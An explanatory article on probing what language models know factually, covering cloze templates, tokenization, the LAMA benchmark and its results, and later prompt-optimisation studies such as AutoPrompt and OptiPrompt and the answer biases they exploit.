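# Testing what language models know: from filling in a masked word to scoring whole statements

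## Facts, blanks and the two kinds of language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly by making it predict withheld words. In the process, it learns grammar and a good deal about the world. A factual-knowledge probe measures how much it has learned about the world. The tester takes a fact from a reference source, for instance that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, turns it into a sentence, and checks whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones. The tester does not train the model further, so a good score has to come from the original training or from lucky guessing, which a careful probe tries to rule out.

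In *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), Youssef, Koraş and colleagues counted 44 datasets that researchers had proposed or used to test what language models know. The datasets that matter most here are LAMA (2019), which hides one word of a sentence and checks the model's guess, and BEAR (2024), which compares complete sentences.

### Triples, templates and the blank

A probe needs many facts in a uniform format, and knowledge bases supply them. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a set of entities, a set of relation types, and a set of triples $(s, r, o)$ that link a subject entity to an object entity by a relation. The triple for the example above is (Uganda, has-capital, Kampala). The order matters because Kampala does not have Uganda as its capital.

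Many probes draw their triples from Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia. It held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. Has-capital is a convenient relation to test because a country normally has one capital, so the question has one right answer. Shares-border-with is harder to score because a country such as Uganda borders several others, and the tester has to decide how to treat a correct neighbour that isn't the one in the triple.

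To turn a triple into a sentence, the tester writes a template for each relation, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]", where [X] is the subject and [Y] is the object. The same template works for every country in the knowledge base. Filling both slots gives "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and leaving out the object gives "The capital of Uganda is ____".

Exercises of this second sort are called cloze tests. Wilson Taylor coined the word in 1953 from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. To measure how readable a passage was, Taylor proposed deleting words mechanically and seeing how well readers could restore them. Matuschak (2022), in notes on Taylor's *“Cloze Procedure”*, points out that Taylor explicitly contrasted this with the sentence-completion exam, in which the examiner picks the blanks to test particular points of information.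 By that distinction, a factual probe is a sentence-completion exam, but the literature on language models uses "cloze" for it.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Common words are usually on the list whole, and the tokenizer builds other words from shorter pieces, called subwords. This keeps the vocabulary small. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) says that about 30,000 pieces can cover collections of text with millions of distinct words. BERT, the Google model used in most of the early probing work, has a vocabulary of about that size. Its tokenizer splits "scrolling" into "scroll" and "##ing", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

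Models have different vocabularies, so the same word can be one token in one model and two in another. BERT itself comes in a "cased" version, which keeps capital letters, and an "uncased" version, which converts everything to lower case before splitting it into tokens. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of Togo. The uncased vocabulary contains "togo" as a single token, but the cased vocabulary has no entry for "Togo", so its tokenizer splits the name into "To" and "##go". Of 194 names of UN member countries, the cased version splits 32%, the uncased version 27%, and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with a different kind of tokenizer, 88%. Splits also depend on spelling. The multilingual version of BERT has a token for "Hamburg", but *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) notes that it splits the French "Hambourg" in two.

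This matters because models predict tokens rather than words. A test whose blank holds exactly one token can only cover answers that are one token long in the model being tested.

### From scores to probabilities

Wherever it has to make a prediction, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores can be of any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides by the total, which makes everything add up to one:

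$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the scores for the blank in "The capital of Uganda is ____" were 3 for Kampala, 2 for Nairobi and −1 for banana. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, so the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

A token's softmax probability depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Adding a fourth token, Entebbe, with a score of 2 lowers the probability of Kampala from 0.72 to 0.57, although Kampala's own score is unchanged. A probability of 0.57 alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has learned the fact, and the true answer has to be compared with the alternatives.

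### One side or both

The two kinds of language model differ in which text they can use to predict a token. Causal models, such as those in the GPT and Llama families, predict each token from the tokens before it. To produce text, they pick a likely next token, add it to the end, and repeat. Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their model with a procedure based on Taylor's cloze test. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and had the model predict the original tokens. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They did not mask them all because the mask token does not appear in the text the model is given later. Hiding the target words is essential because a network that uses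 the context on both sides of every position could otherwise recover them indirectly, through their neighbours, which would make the prediction trivial.

The table shows the context available to each kind of model in a shorter template for the same relation, "[X]'s capital is [Y]". Each word counts as one token.

| Token to predict | Available to a causal model | Available to a masked model |
| --- | --- | --- |
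| Uganda's | (nothing yet) | ____ capital is Kampala |
| capital | Uganda's | Uganda's ____ is Kampala |
| is | Uganda's capital | Uganda's capital ____ Kampala |
| Kampala | Uganda's capital is | Uganda's capital is ____ |

Both kinds of model have the same words available only in the last row. This is a good reason to put the object at the end of a template. If the template were "[Y] is the capital of [X]", a causal model would have to predict Kampala before Uganda had been mentioned.

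### The probability of a whole sentence

For a causal model, the step from single tokens to a sentence is easy. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a sequence as the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This equation is exact, and a causal model computes each factor on the right. The product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to work with, so people use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is a sum of the factors' logarithms and ranks sentences in the same order.

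Take "Uganda's capital is Kampala" and some made-up probabilities. Say the model gives "Uganda's" a probability of 0.001 as an opening, "capital" 0.02 after that, "is" 0.5, and "Kampala" 0.4. The product is 0.000004. In natural logarithms the sum is

$$-6.91 - 3.91 - 0.69 - 0.92 = -12.43$$

These log-likelihoods are negative, and the closer one is to zero, the more probable the sentence. If Nairobi replaces Kampala and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the first three terms stay the same, the last becomes −3.00, and the total is −14.51. The true sentence scores 2.08 higher, which is the logarithm of 8, because Kampala's probability of 0.4 is eight times Nairobi's 0.05. An answer that takes up two tokens, as Togo does in cased BERT's vocabulary, would contribute two terms to the sum.

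There is no such formula for a masked model. It can supply a probability for "Kampala" given "Uganda's", and for "Uganda's" given "Kampala", but multiplying them counts the connection between the two words twice, so the product is not the probability of the sentence. Wiland and colleagues say that a sentence-level log-likelihood is "not clearly defined" for these models. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LAMA, puts "language models" in quotation marks when discussing the two-sided kind. Later researchers used a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides each token in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

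### What counts as knowing

Researchers have not agreed on what it means for a language model to "know" a fact. Safavi and Koutra observed in 2021 that different studies set their own standards for what a model should know and so reached different conclusions. But probes in the LAMA tradition share a modest working definition: a model knows a fact if, given the subject and the relation, it assigns the true object a higher probability than the other candidates.

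The usual summary of the results is P@1 (precision at one), the fraction of questions for which the model ranks the true object first. This score has to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of candidates. A model that guesses at random will get about 25% with four candidates and close to 0% with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) offer a more graded version. They pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If a model ranks Nairobi first, the correct answer Kampala second, and Kigali and Entebbe below them, Kampala wins two of its three pairs, so the model gets two thirds on this measure and zero on P@1. Gekhman and colleagues also define knowledge "relative to a scoring method", so a model can know a fact by one method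 and not by another. This definition accurately describes how probing is done, though it is philosophically awkward.

In philosophy, knowing something requires at least that it be true and that one believe it, as *Belief in the Machine* (2024) explains. A probe takes the truth from the knowledge base and uses the model's ranking of answers as a substitute for belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) partly accepts this substitute. It counts a model as believing a statement if the model has high confidence in it relative to the alternatives, but rejects raw probability as a criterion because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. One of the philosophical accounts it examines also requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, which LAMA-style probes do not check. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) answered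 that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. A probe that tested only the first of these statements would record it as a known fact.

One can also argue in the opposite direction, from knowledge to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the simplest form of the argument, in which many models can say what the capital of France is, so they know it, and to know is to believe. If "know" means only that Paris outranks the other candidates, the conclusion does not follow. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) avoids the word "knowledge" because it is hard to establish that a model has justified true belief, and this caution seems wiser. Petroni and colleagues also cautioned that BERT's good results might come from patterns of which words occur together, without any understanding of the sentences.

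A model can also rank the right answer first among the candidates without giving it as output. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines mastering a fact as producing a correct answer to the corresponding question. This is closer to what users care about, but the output depends on the question's wording and the procedure for picking tokens. A model that generates text one token at a time can start with tokens that are likely at that point and end with an answer it rates as less probable overall than the correct one. And after "The capital of Uganda is", a model may well rate Kampala far above Nairobi but rate the word "a" above both, as in "a city of two million people".

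"Probe" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use it for a separate small model that is used to infer whether a language model represents a sentence as true from its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They compare this to inferring a person's belief from a brain scan. They argue that a belief should be accurate and coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and play a part in what the model goes on to write. The probes in the rest of this account use only output probabilities.

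Testing a model's internal activations and testing its output probabilities can give different results. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of three open models of seven to nine billion parameters and tested it on about 1,700 questions. It ranked answers better than any method based on output probabilities, by 40% on average in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So a model that does badly on an output-based probe may still hold the fact in a form that its output probabilities do not reveal.

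## LAMA in 2019: predicting one hidden word

The first widely used factual probe was LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London presented at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2019. They wanted to know whether a language model could replace a knowledge base that programs build from text. Building one takes a chain of programs that find the names in a passage, identify the entity each name refers to, and classify the relations between the entities. These programs often need hand-labelled training data, and an error early in the chain causes more errors later. One can skip the chain by having a language model complete "Dante was born in ____".

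### Four sources of facts

LAMA contains 51,329 facts. About two thirds come from T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples that a program matched to Wikipedia sentences expressing them. Petroni and colleagues used 41 T-REx relations and at most 1,000 facts for each, 34,039 in total. The matching makes mistakes, but T-REx's creators measured its accuracy at 97.8% on a test set.

Google-RE is a set of about 60,000 facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. It covers five relations, and LAMA includes three of them: place of birth, date of birth and place of death (5,527 facts in total). LAMA leaves out the other two because their answers were mostly longer than one token. ConceptNet supplied 11,458 commonsense facts, such as that ravens can fly and that birds have feathers. The last source, the question-answering dataset SQuAD, supplied 305 questions that make sense without their original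 passages.

For Google-RE and T-REx, LAMA uses one handwritten template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]". ConceptNet needed no templates because it grew out of a collection of everyday sentences. For each ConceptNet fact, LAMA uses a sentence from that collection that contains both the subject and the object, and hides the object. The SQuAD questions were rewritten one at a time, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ____".

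Most later researchers used only the T-REx part, so a "LAMA score" in the literature is usually a T-REx score.

### Six models and one blank

Petroni and colleagues tested six models. Two were causal models, fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL, both trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Two were versions of ELMo, an older design that combines a network that reads left to right with another that reads right to left. The last two were the masked models BERT-base and BERT-large, which have 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Both were trained on 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books.

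The researchers queried each model in a way that matched its training. For the T-REx sentence "Patrick Oboya plays in ____ position", for example, they gave a causal model only "Patrick Oboya plays in" and used its probabilities for the next token. For ELMo, they averaged the left-to-right network's probabilities after "in" and the right-to-left network's probabilities before "position". They gave BERT the whole sentence with a mask token in the blank and used its probabilities for the masked token.

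ELMo has a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens and BERT about 30,000, and the right answer is harder to rank first in a larger vocabulary. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ranked only the tokens that all the models shared, about 21,000, with capital letters kept. A model got a point if the true object ranked first.

### Can LAMA test causal models?

Two of the six models originally tested with LAMA were causal, so the statement by Wiland and colleagues, in their paper on BEAR, that LAMA "excludes causal LMs such as the GPT-family" needs qualifying. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, a later probe for causal models, also note that the LAMA paper tested more than masked models.

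The LAMA tests did not include GPT models, for practical reasons. The first GPT had a lower-case vocabulary, which did not fit a case-sensitive test. OpenAI had not released the large version of GPT-2, and the small version answered under 1% of the questions in a standard benchmark. However, the published code, Facebook Research's *LAMA* (2019), includes a connector for the first GPT and a lower-case version of the shared vocabulary.

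Causal models can't use the words after the blank, but on T-REx this has little effect on their scores. *AutoPrompt* (2020), a paper on generating templates automatically, lists all 41 T-REx templates with BERT's score on each. The object comes last in 35 of them. The other six have words after it. In "[X] and [Y] are twin cities", for example, a causal model would have to predict the second city from "[X] and" alone. BERT had the full sentence for these six relations and still scored below 3% on each. Together they add only about 0.1 points to BERT-base's T-REx average of 31.1%, so the words after the blank explain almost none of BERT's lead over causal models.

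A less obvious handicap, which may matter more, is that a causal model's input doesn't indicate that the answer is a single token. For a masked model, a mask token followed by a full stop is good evidence of this. Without it, a causal model can reasonably put much of its probability on "the" or "a", as the start of a longer answer. *Toolformer* (2023) tested causal models on the LAMA items where the blank comes last, and allowed for this by accepting the right word anywhere in the first five words the model produced.

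Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, applied the original procedure to GPT-2, using the roughly 29,000 T-REx facts whose answers are in both GPT's and BERT's vocabularies. With LAMA's own templates, the largest GPT-2 scored 22.8%, BERT-large 33.5% and RoBERTa-large, another masked model, 22.1%. LAMA can therefore test causal models, though a low score may partly reflect the format. More recently, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, had causal models complete T-REx statements and counted exact matches. SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 57.2%, which isn't directly comparable with the figures from 2019 because the scoring was different.

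### When several answers are right

Wiland and colleagues criticise how LAMA handles relations with several true objects. In their example, "Germany shares a border with ____", LAMA has "Poland" as the answer and, they say, marks "Denmark" as wrong.

The original procedure guarded against this. Before ranking the candidates, Petroni and colleagues removed all the other objects that their data listed as valid for the same subject and relation. For example, if the data contained triples for both Poland and Denmark, they removed Denmark when testing Poland, so a model could not lose a point by preferring Denmark.

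But the safeguard worked only for answers that were in the data. Kalo and Fichtel found that only 1,035 of LAMA's 31,479 queries, about 3%, list more than one answer. Many-to-many relations, such as sharing a border, make up 38% of the T-REx facts, so most of these facts must have a single listed answer where several are correct, and the criticism holds. One of the published examples is "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ____", where the expected answer is Uganda. BERT-large ranked Uganda second, behind India, with which Kenya also has diplomatic relations. *AutoPrompt* gives BERT a score of 2.8% on this relation as a whole, which reflects gaps in the answer key more than gaps in what BERT knows.

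### Why one token, and why only objects

Petroni and colleagues allowed only single-token answers because producing a longer answer involves extra settings, such as how many partial answers to track and how to compensate for length. The score would then depend on those settings as well as on what the model had learned. Generating several tokens with a two-sided model was also still an open research problem. Some later probes, such as KAMEL, include longer answers.

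LAMA hides only objects, because a tester can get at subjects by reversing the relation. For example, hiding the object of "contained-by" is equivalent to hiding the subject of "contains". LAMA does not hide relations, because a relation usually takes several words to express and can be worded in many ways, which makes it unclear what answer would be correct.

They also argued that the score is a lower bound on what a model knows, because a model that fails on one wording might succeed on another. They used one template per relation, and when they tried alternatives, some worked better and some worse. They compared this to a traditional knowledge base, which stores a relation under one identifier. If the identifier is "works-for" and the user asks for "is-working-for", the knowledge base returns nothing, even though it contains the fact.

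This argument holds for wording, but it assumes that a model gets a point only when it knows the fact. A model can also guess, and researchers showed in 2020 and 2021 that skewed answer distributions and names that hinted at the answer made guessing easier than it looked. The score is therefore a lower bound on how often some wording would produce the right token, which is not quite a lower bound on knowledge.

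### The scores

The researchers compared the models with three kinds of baseline. The simplest ranks words by how often they are the answer for a given relation in the test data, ignoring the subject. Because it uses the test answers, it gets the best possible score for a model that always makes the same guess for that relation.

The second baseline is a relation extractor, a program trained to find triples in text. The researchers gave it the Wikipedia sentences known to express the test facts, and it built a small knowledge base from them. In one version, it had to match the subject's name exactly. In the other, an "oracle" did the matching, so the program got credit for the object if it extracted any triple of the right relation from the sentence, even one with the wrong subject.

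For SQuAD, the researchers compared the language models with DrQA, a question-answering system that searches for relevant articles and extracts an answer from them. They limited DrQA to single-token answers too.

The table gives P@1 in percent. The supervised baseline is the extractor with the oracle for Google-RE and T-REx, and DrQA for SQuAD.

| Source | Facts | Frequent objects | Supervised baseline | Transformer-XL | ELMo 5.5B | BERT-base | BERT-large |
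| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 36.5 | 13.1 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 18.0 | 6.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 7.1 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 5.7 | 6.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
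| SQuAD | 305 | – | 37.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

BERT-large's 32.3% on T-REx is the best-known number in the paper. It is close to the 33.8% of the extractor with the oracle and far above the 6.1% of the extractor without it, but only about ten points above the frequency baseline, which only the two BERT models beat. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large beat that baseline by little more than two points.

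BERT-large's near tie with the extractor depends on how the researchers averaged. They took the mean of each relation's P@1 over the 41 relations, so a relation with 300 facts counts as much as one with 1,000. The one-to-one group contains only two relations, both about capitals: "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and "The capital of [X] is [Y]". (*AutoPrompt* reports 73.9% and 62.2% for BERT on these two, which average to the 68.0% in the table.) BERT-large averaged 74.5% on them and the extractor 10.0%. Without them, BERT-large's overall average falls to 30.1% and the extractor's rises to 35.0%. According to *AutoPrompt*, the extractor had also never been trained to predict two of the 41 relations, so its average probably understates its ability a little.

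On Google-RE, BERT-large beat the extractor with the oracle by 2.9 points, even though the extractor was given a sentence stating each fact. Both scores are low, and on dates of birth BERT-large got only 1.4%, slightly worse than always guessing the most common answers. On SQuAD, it scored less than half of what DrQA did, but the gap narrows if the right answer only has to be in the top ten, where BERT-large got 57.1% and DrQA 63.5%. On T-REx, BERT had the right object in its top ten about 60% of the time and in its top hundred about 80%.

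The scores are poor evidence on whether masked models learn facts better than causal ones. BERT was trained on about thirty times as much text as Transformer-XL, and Petroni and colleagues say they compared existing models as they were, not designs or training methods. Transformer-XL also did much better on T-REx than ELMo 5.5B, even though ELMo 5.5B used the context on both sides of the blank and was trained on more than fifty times as much text.

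### Two predictions

The paper lists BERT-large's top five predictions for some randomly chosen sentences, with each prediction's log probability. Two of these examples are below, with the log probabilities converted to probabilities.

| Sentence | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPod Touch is produced by ____ | Apple (0.20) | Nokia (0.18) | Sony (0.14) | Samsung (0.07) | Intel (0.05) |
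| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____ | Rome (0.17) | Florence (0.17) | Naples (0.15) | Milan (0.09) | Bologna (0.08) |

The correct answers are Apple and Florence. BERT-large gets a point for the iPod, although it rates Nokia almost as probable as Apple. It gets no point for Conti, an Italian composer, even though its reported probabilities for Florence and Rome are equal. The two results are nearly the same, but P@1 counts only the first as knowledge.

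In both rows, all five predictions are of the right type, electronics companies in the first and Italian cities in the second. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large generally predicted the right type even when its answer was wrong. A model could easily infer "an Italian city" from Conti's name without having learned anything about him. A lucky guess among five or six cities would then look the same as a learned fact.

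### Association or knowledge

The researchers warned that BERT-large's good results on Google-RE might not come about "for the right reasons", because the model could have learned merely which words occur together. The sentences stating the Google-RE facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text.

Some of the LAMA paper's own measurements fit this worry. On T-REx, BERT-large's P@1 tended to be higher when the object appeared more often in the training text, but how often the subject appeared made no such difference. If the model were learning facts about particular subjects, one would expect it to do better on subjects it had read more about. P@1 was also higher when the subject and object had similar word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how a word is used). However, BERT was more often right when it gave its first choice a high probability, so its scores carried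 some information about which answers to trust.

The LAMA paper also tested how much the wording mattered. It took up to 100 facts per relation and, for each fact, hid the object in ten different Wikipedia sentences. The rank of the right answer varied least for the two BERTs and ELMo 5.5B. This consistency may not reflect robust knowledge, because these models had trained on more of Wikipedia than the two causal models and were more likely to have seen the test sentences in training.

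### What readers took from it

The paper showed that, for facts with one-token answers, a model trained to fill in blanks could rank the right word first among 21,000 about a third of the time with no further training. This surprised people in 2019. The "knowledge base" in the paper's comparison is the one that the relation extractor built from sentences, not Wikidata. Wikidata supplied the T-REx answers, so it would score 100% by construction. Petroni and colleagues suggested only that language models might in the future become a viable alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

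Some later accounts were less cautious than the paper. The paper says that the parameters of language models "appear to store" vast amounts of linguistic knowledge, while Synced (2019), a trade publication, reported that they "have stored" it. In 2021, Liu and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their best model "recovers 64% (P@1) of world knowledge", by which they meant those 29,000 single-token facts, after training the prompt on additional examples. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) was more careful, describing BERT-large as competitive with supervised systems and repeating that the score was a lower bound.

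The broader idea that language models store factual knowledge in their parameters has lasted. Feldman and colleagues cite the LAMA paper for it and treat it as common ground. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a model write an encyclopedia of what it knows, adds the newer complaint that LAMA and later benchmarks measure "only what the experimenter thought to ask".

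## 2020 to 2021: what else raises a fill-in-the-blank score

Petroni and colleagues had called the LAMA score a lower bound, since a better wording might raise it. Over the next two years, researchers found wordings that raised BERT-base's score on the T-REx facts from 31.1% to 48.6% without changing BERT at all. Others asked what the extra points measured. Many of them turned out to come from regularities in the test data, and the same regularities cast doubt on the original 31.1%. (Three of the papers went online in November 2019 and came out formally in 2020, so they carry the earlier date here.)

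### Rewording the question

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, started from the idea that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the tester's template. BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second for "DirectX is developed by ____", but ranked Microsoft first by a small margin for "DirectX is created by ____".

They produced new templates in two ways. The first was to search Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and keep the words that connect them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[X] was born in [Y]". In some sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", the important word ("capital") comes before both names, so they used a grammatical parse to find the linking phrase. The second way was to paraphrase an existing template by translating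 it into German and back. They then tested up to 40 candidates per relation from each method on a separate set of Wikidata facts that did not overlap with LAMA.

With the best single template for each relation, BERT-base rose from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining the answers from many templates, with weights learned from the separate facts, raised BERT-base to 39.6% and BERT-large to 43.9%. BERT-large reached 56.1% when it got credit if any one template worked. That last figure overestimates its knowledge, because a model with forty tries at a question will sometimes get the answer right by luck.

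Some of the gains came from changing a single word. Replacing "plays in [Y] position" with "plays at [Y] position" added 23.2 points on that relation. For a person's religion, "[X] who converted to [Y]" scored 60 points higher than LAMA's "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion".

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel to test this sensitivity. It has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, which they collected from LAMA, Jiang and colleagues' templates, Wikipedia sentences and their own knowledge of English. Graduate students judged sampled templates to mean the same as LAMA's in 95.5% of cases.

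A consistent model gives the same answer to "Homeland premiered on ____" and "Homeland originally aired on ____", whether or not the answer is right. For a relation with $n$ templates, consistency is the share of the $n(n-1)/2$ template pairs on which the model's two answers match. The researchers measured it on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer per subject. They also restricted each model's answers to the objects listed for the relation, so that it could not fill a blank meant for a network with a word like "tv".

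The table gives their results in percent. Accuracy is measured with LAMA's own template, and the last column counts a fact only if the model got it right with every template.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most frequent object | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
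| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |

By the strictest count, which requires a model to get a fact right in every wording, BERT-large scores 29.5%. That is six points better than a constant guess, while both RoBERTa models score below the constant guess. This standard is harsh because some relations have as many as 20 templates, and one awkward wording is enough to fail a fact. By the most lenient count, which requires only one success, BERT-large scores 65.7% on the same facts.

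Knowledge and consistency were somewhat related. On facts that BERT-large got right at least once, its answers matched on 65.2% of pairs, compared with 48.1% on the rest. Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT further with a penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases. Its consistency improved even on relations not covered in this training, but was still far from perfect.

### Prompts that learn the answers

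One word can make a difference of 23 points, and *AutoPrompt*, by Taylor Shin and colleagues, uses a computer to search for the words. Its prompt (the text around the blank) consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank. All the triggers start as mask tokens. At each step, the program picks one trigger and uses the model's gradients to estimate which vocabulary tokens would most increase the probability of the right answers. Gradients indicate how small changes in the input would change the output. The program then tries the most promising tokens and keeps the best. For each relation, it learns from up to 1,000 facts that are not in the LAMA test.

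The resulting prompts are rarely normal English. For the relation between musicians and the genre they play, one prompt read "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ____". But these prompts raised BERT-base's score to 43.3%, and the researchers concluded that BERT held more factual knowledge than people had thought. They tried to keep the program from putting answers into the prompts by banning proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training facts, but they acknowledged that the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

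Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, took the search a step further and then tested whether its results meant anything. A model converts each input token into a vector before doing anything else with it. Their method, OptiPrompt, drops the requirement that the triggers be real tokens and adjusts the vectors directly. For training facts $(s_1, o_1), \dots, (s_n, o_n)$ and adjustable vectors $V$, it minimises the average

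$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(o_i \mid s_i, V)$$

while leaving the model itself untouched. This brought BERT-base to 48.6%.

People had assumed that training on separate facts was harmless, because knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help anyone find John Donne's birthplace. Zhong and colleagues checked this with two simple programs that contain no language model. One always gives the most common training answer for the relation. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the tokens $w_i$ of the subject's name, and scores each object by

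$$\text{score}(o) = P(o \mid r)\prod_i P(o \mid w_i)$$

The first program scored 17.3% on LAMA and the second scored 24.6%. On the member-of relation, the second scored 59.6%, apparently by learning that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

That shows the regularities exist. To see whether a prompt can exploit them, the researchers ran the same searches on a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which had learned no facts. AutoPrompt scored 0%. OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on a slightly reduced test set, compared with 50.8% on the same set with the real BERT. Almost all the correct answers came from a prompt that made the random network give the most common answer every time.

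AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random network does not rule out that its prompts exploit common training answers, since the search may be too hard on such a network. With pretrained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that drew the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____" produced "bishop" for every person in the test. Jiang and colleagues' more natural templates had some of the same bias. Adding "a" to one of them, to make "[X] has the position of a ____", raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share is 27.3%.

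Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA's facts into easy and hard. They called a fact easy if the naive Bayes classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random parameters or random input vectors did so after training on the same facts.

| Source of the prompt | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All (34,039) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA's handwritten templates | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
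| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt's overall figure is about a point lower than in the original paper, probably because the two groups used slightly different vocabularies. Its lead over the handwritten templates shrinks from 11 points to 2.4 on the hard facts, so most of it could have come from the training facts. OptiPrompt keeps a lead of 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is the best evidence in this group of papers that a better prompt can uncover facts a plain question misses. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, some hard facts may be predictable from the training facts in ways their three programs didn't find. A model may also know an easy fact without relying on the training facts. In their 2023 survey of the field, Youssef and colleagues still considered it unclear whether optimised prompts add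 knowledge of their own.

### Antarctica

The on-continent relation shows how much lopsided answers can distort a score. Antarctica is the correct answer to 72% of LAMA's questions for this relation. BERT-base scores 25.4% with LAMA's template ("[X] is located in [Y]"), 78.6% with AutoPrompt and 86.3% with OptiPrompt. With OptiPrompt, the random network scores 72.3% by answering Antarctica to every question.

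On the 270 continent questions that Zhong and colleagues classed as hard, the handwritten template scored 3.0%, AutoPrompt 27.8% and OptiPrompt 50.7%. One of these questions is about Snowdon, a mountain in Wales. BERT answered "Antarctica" with both learned prompts and "Wales" with the handwritten template. "Wales" is true, but LAMA counted it as wrong because the expected answer was "Europe". The handwritten template never mentions continents, so it understates what BERT knows about this relation, while the learned prompts overstate it.

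Other relations are also lopsided. Jiang and colleagues noticed that French is the answer to more than half of the native-language questions. They proposed computing accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaging the results, so that French counts no more than Swedish. By this measure, the score for a constant guess falls from 22.0% to 2.2%, while BERT-base's score with LAMA's templates falls only from 31.1% to 22.8%.

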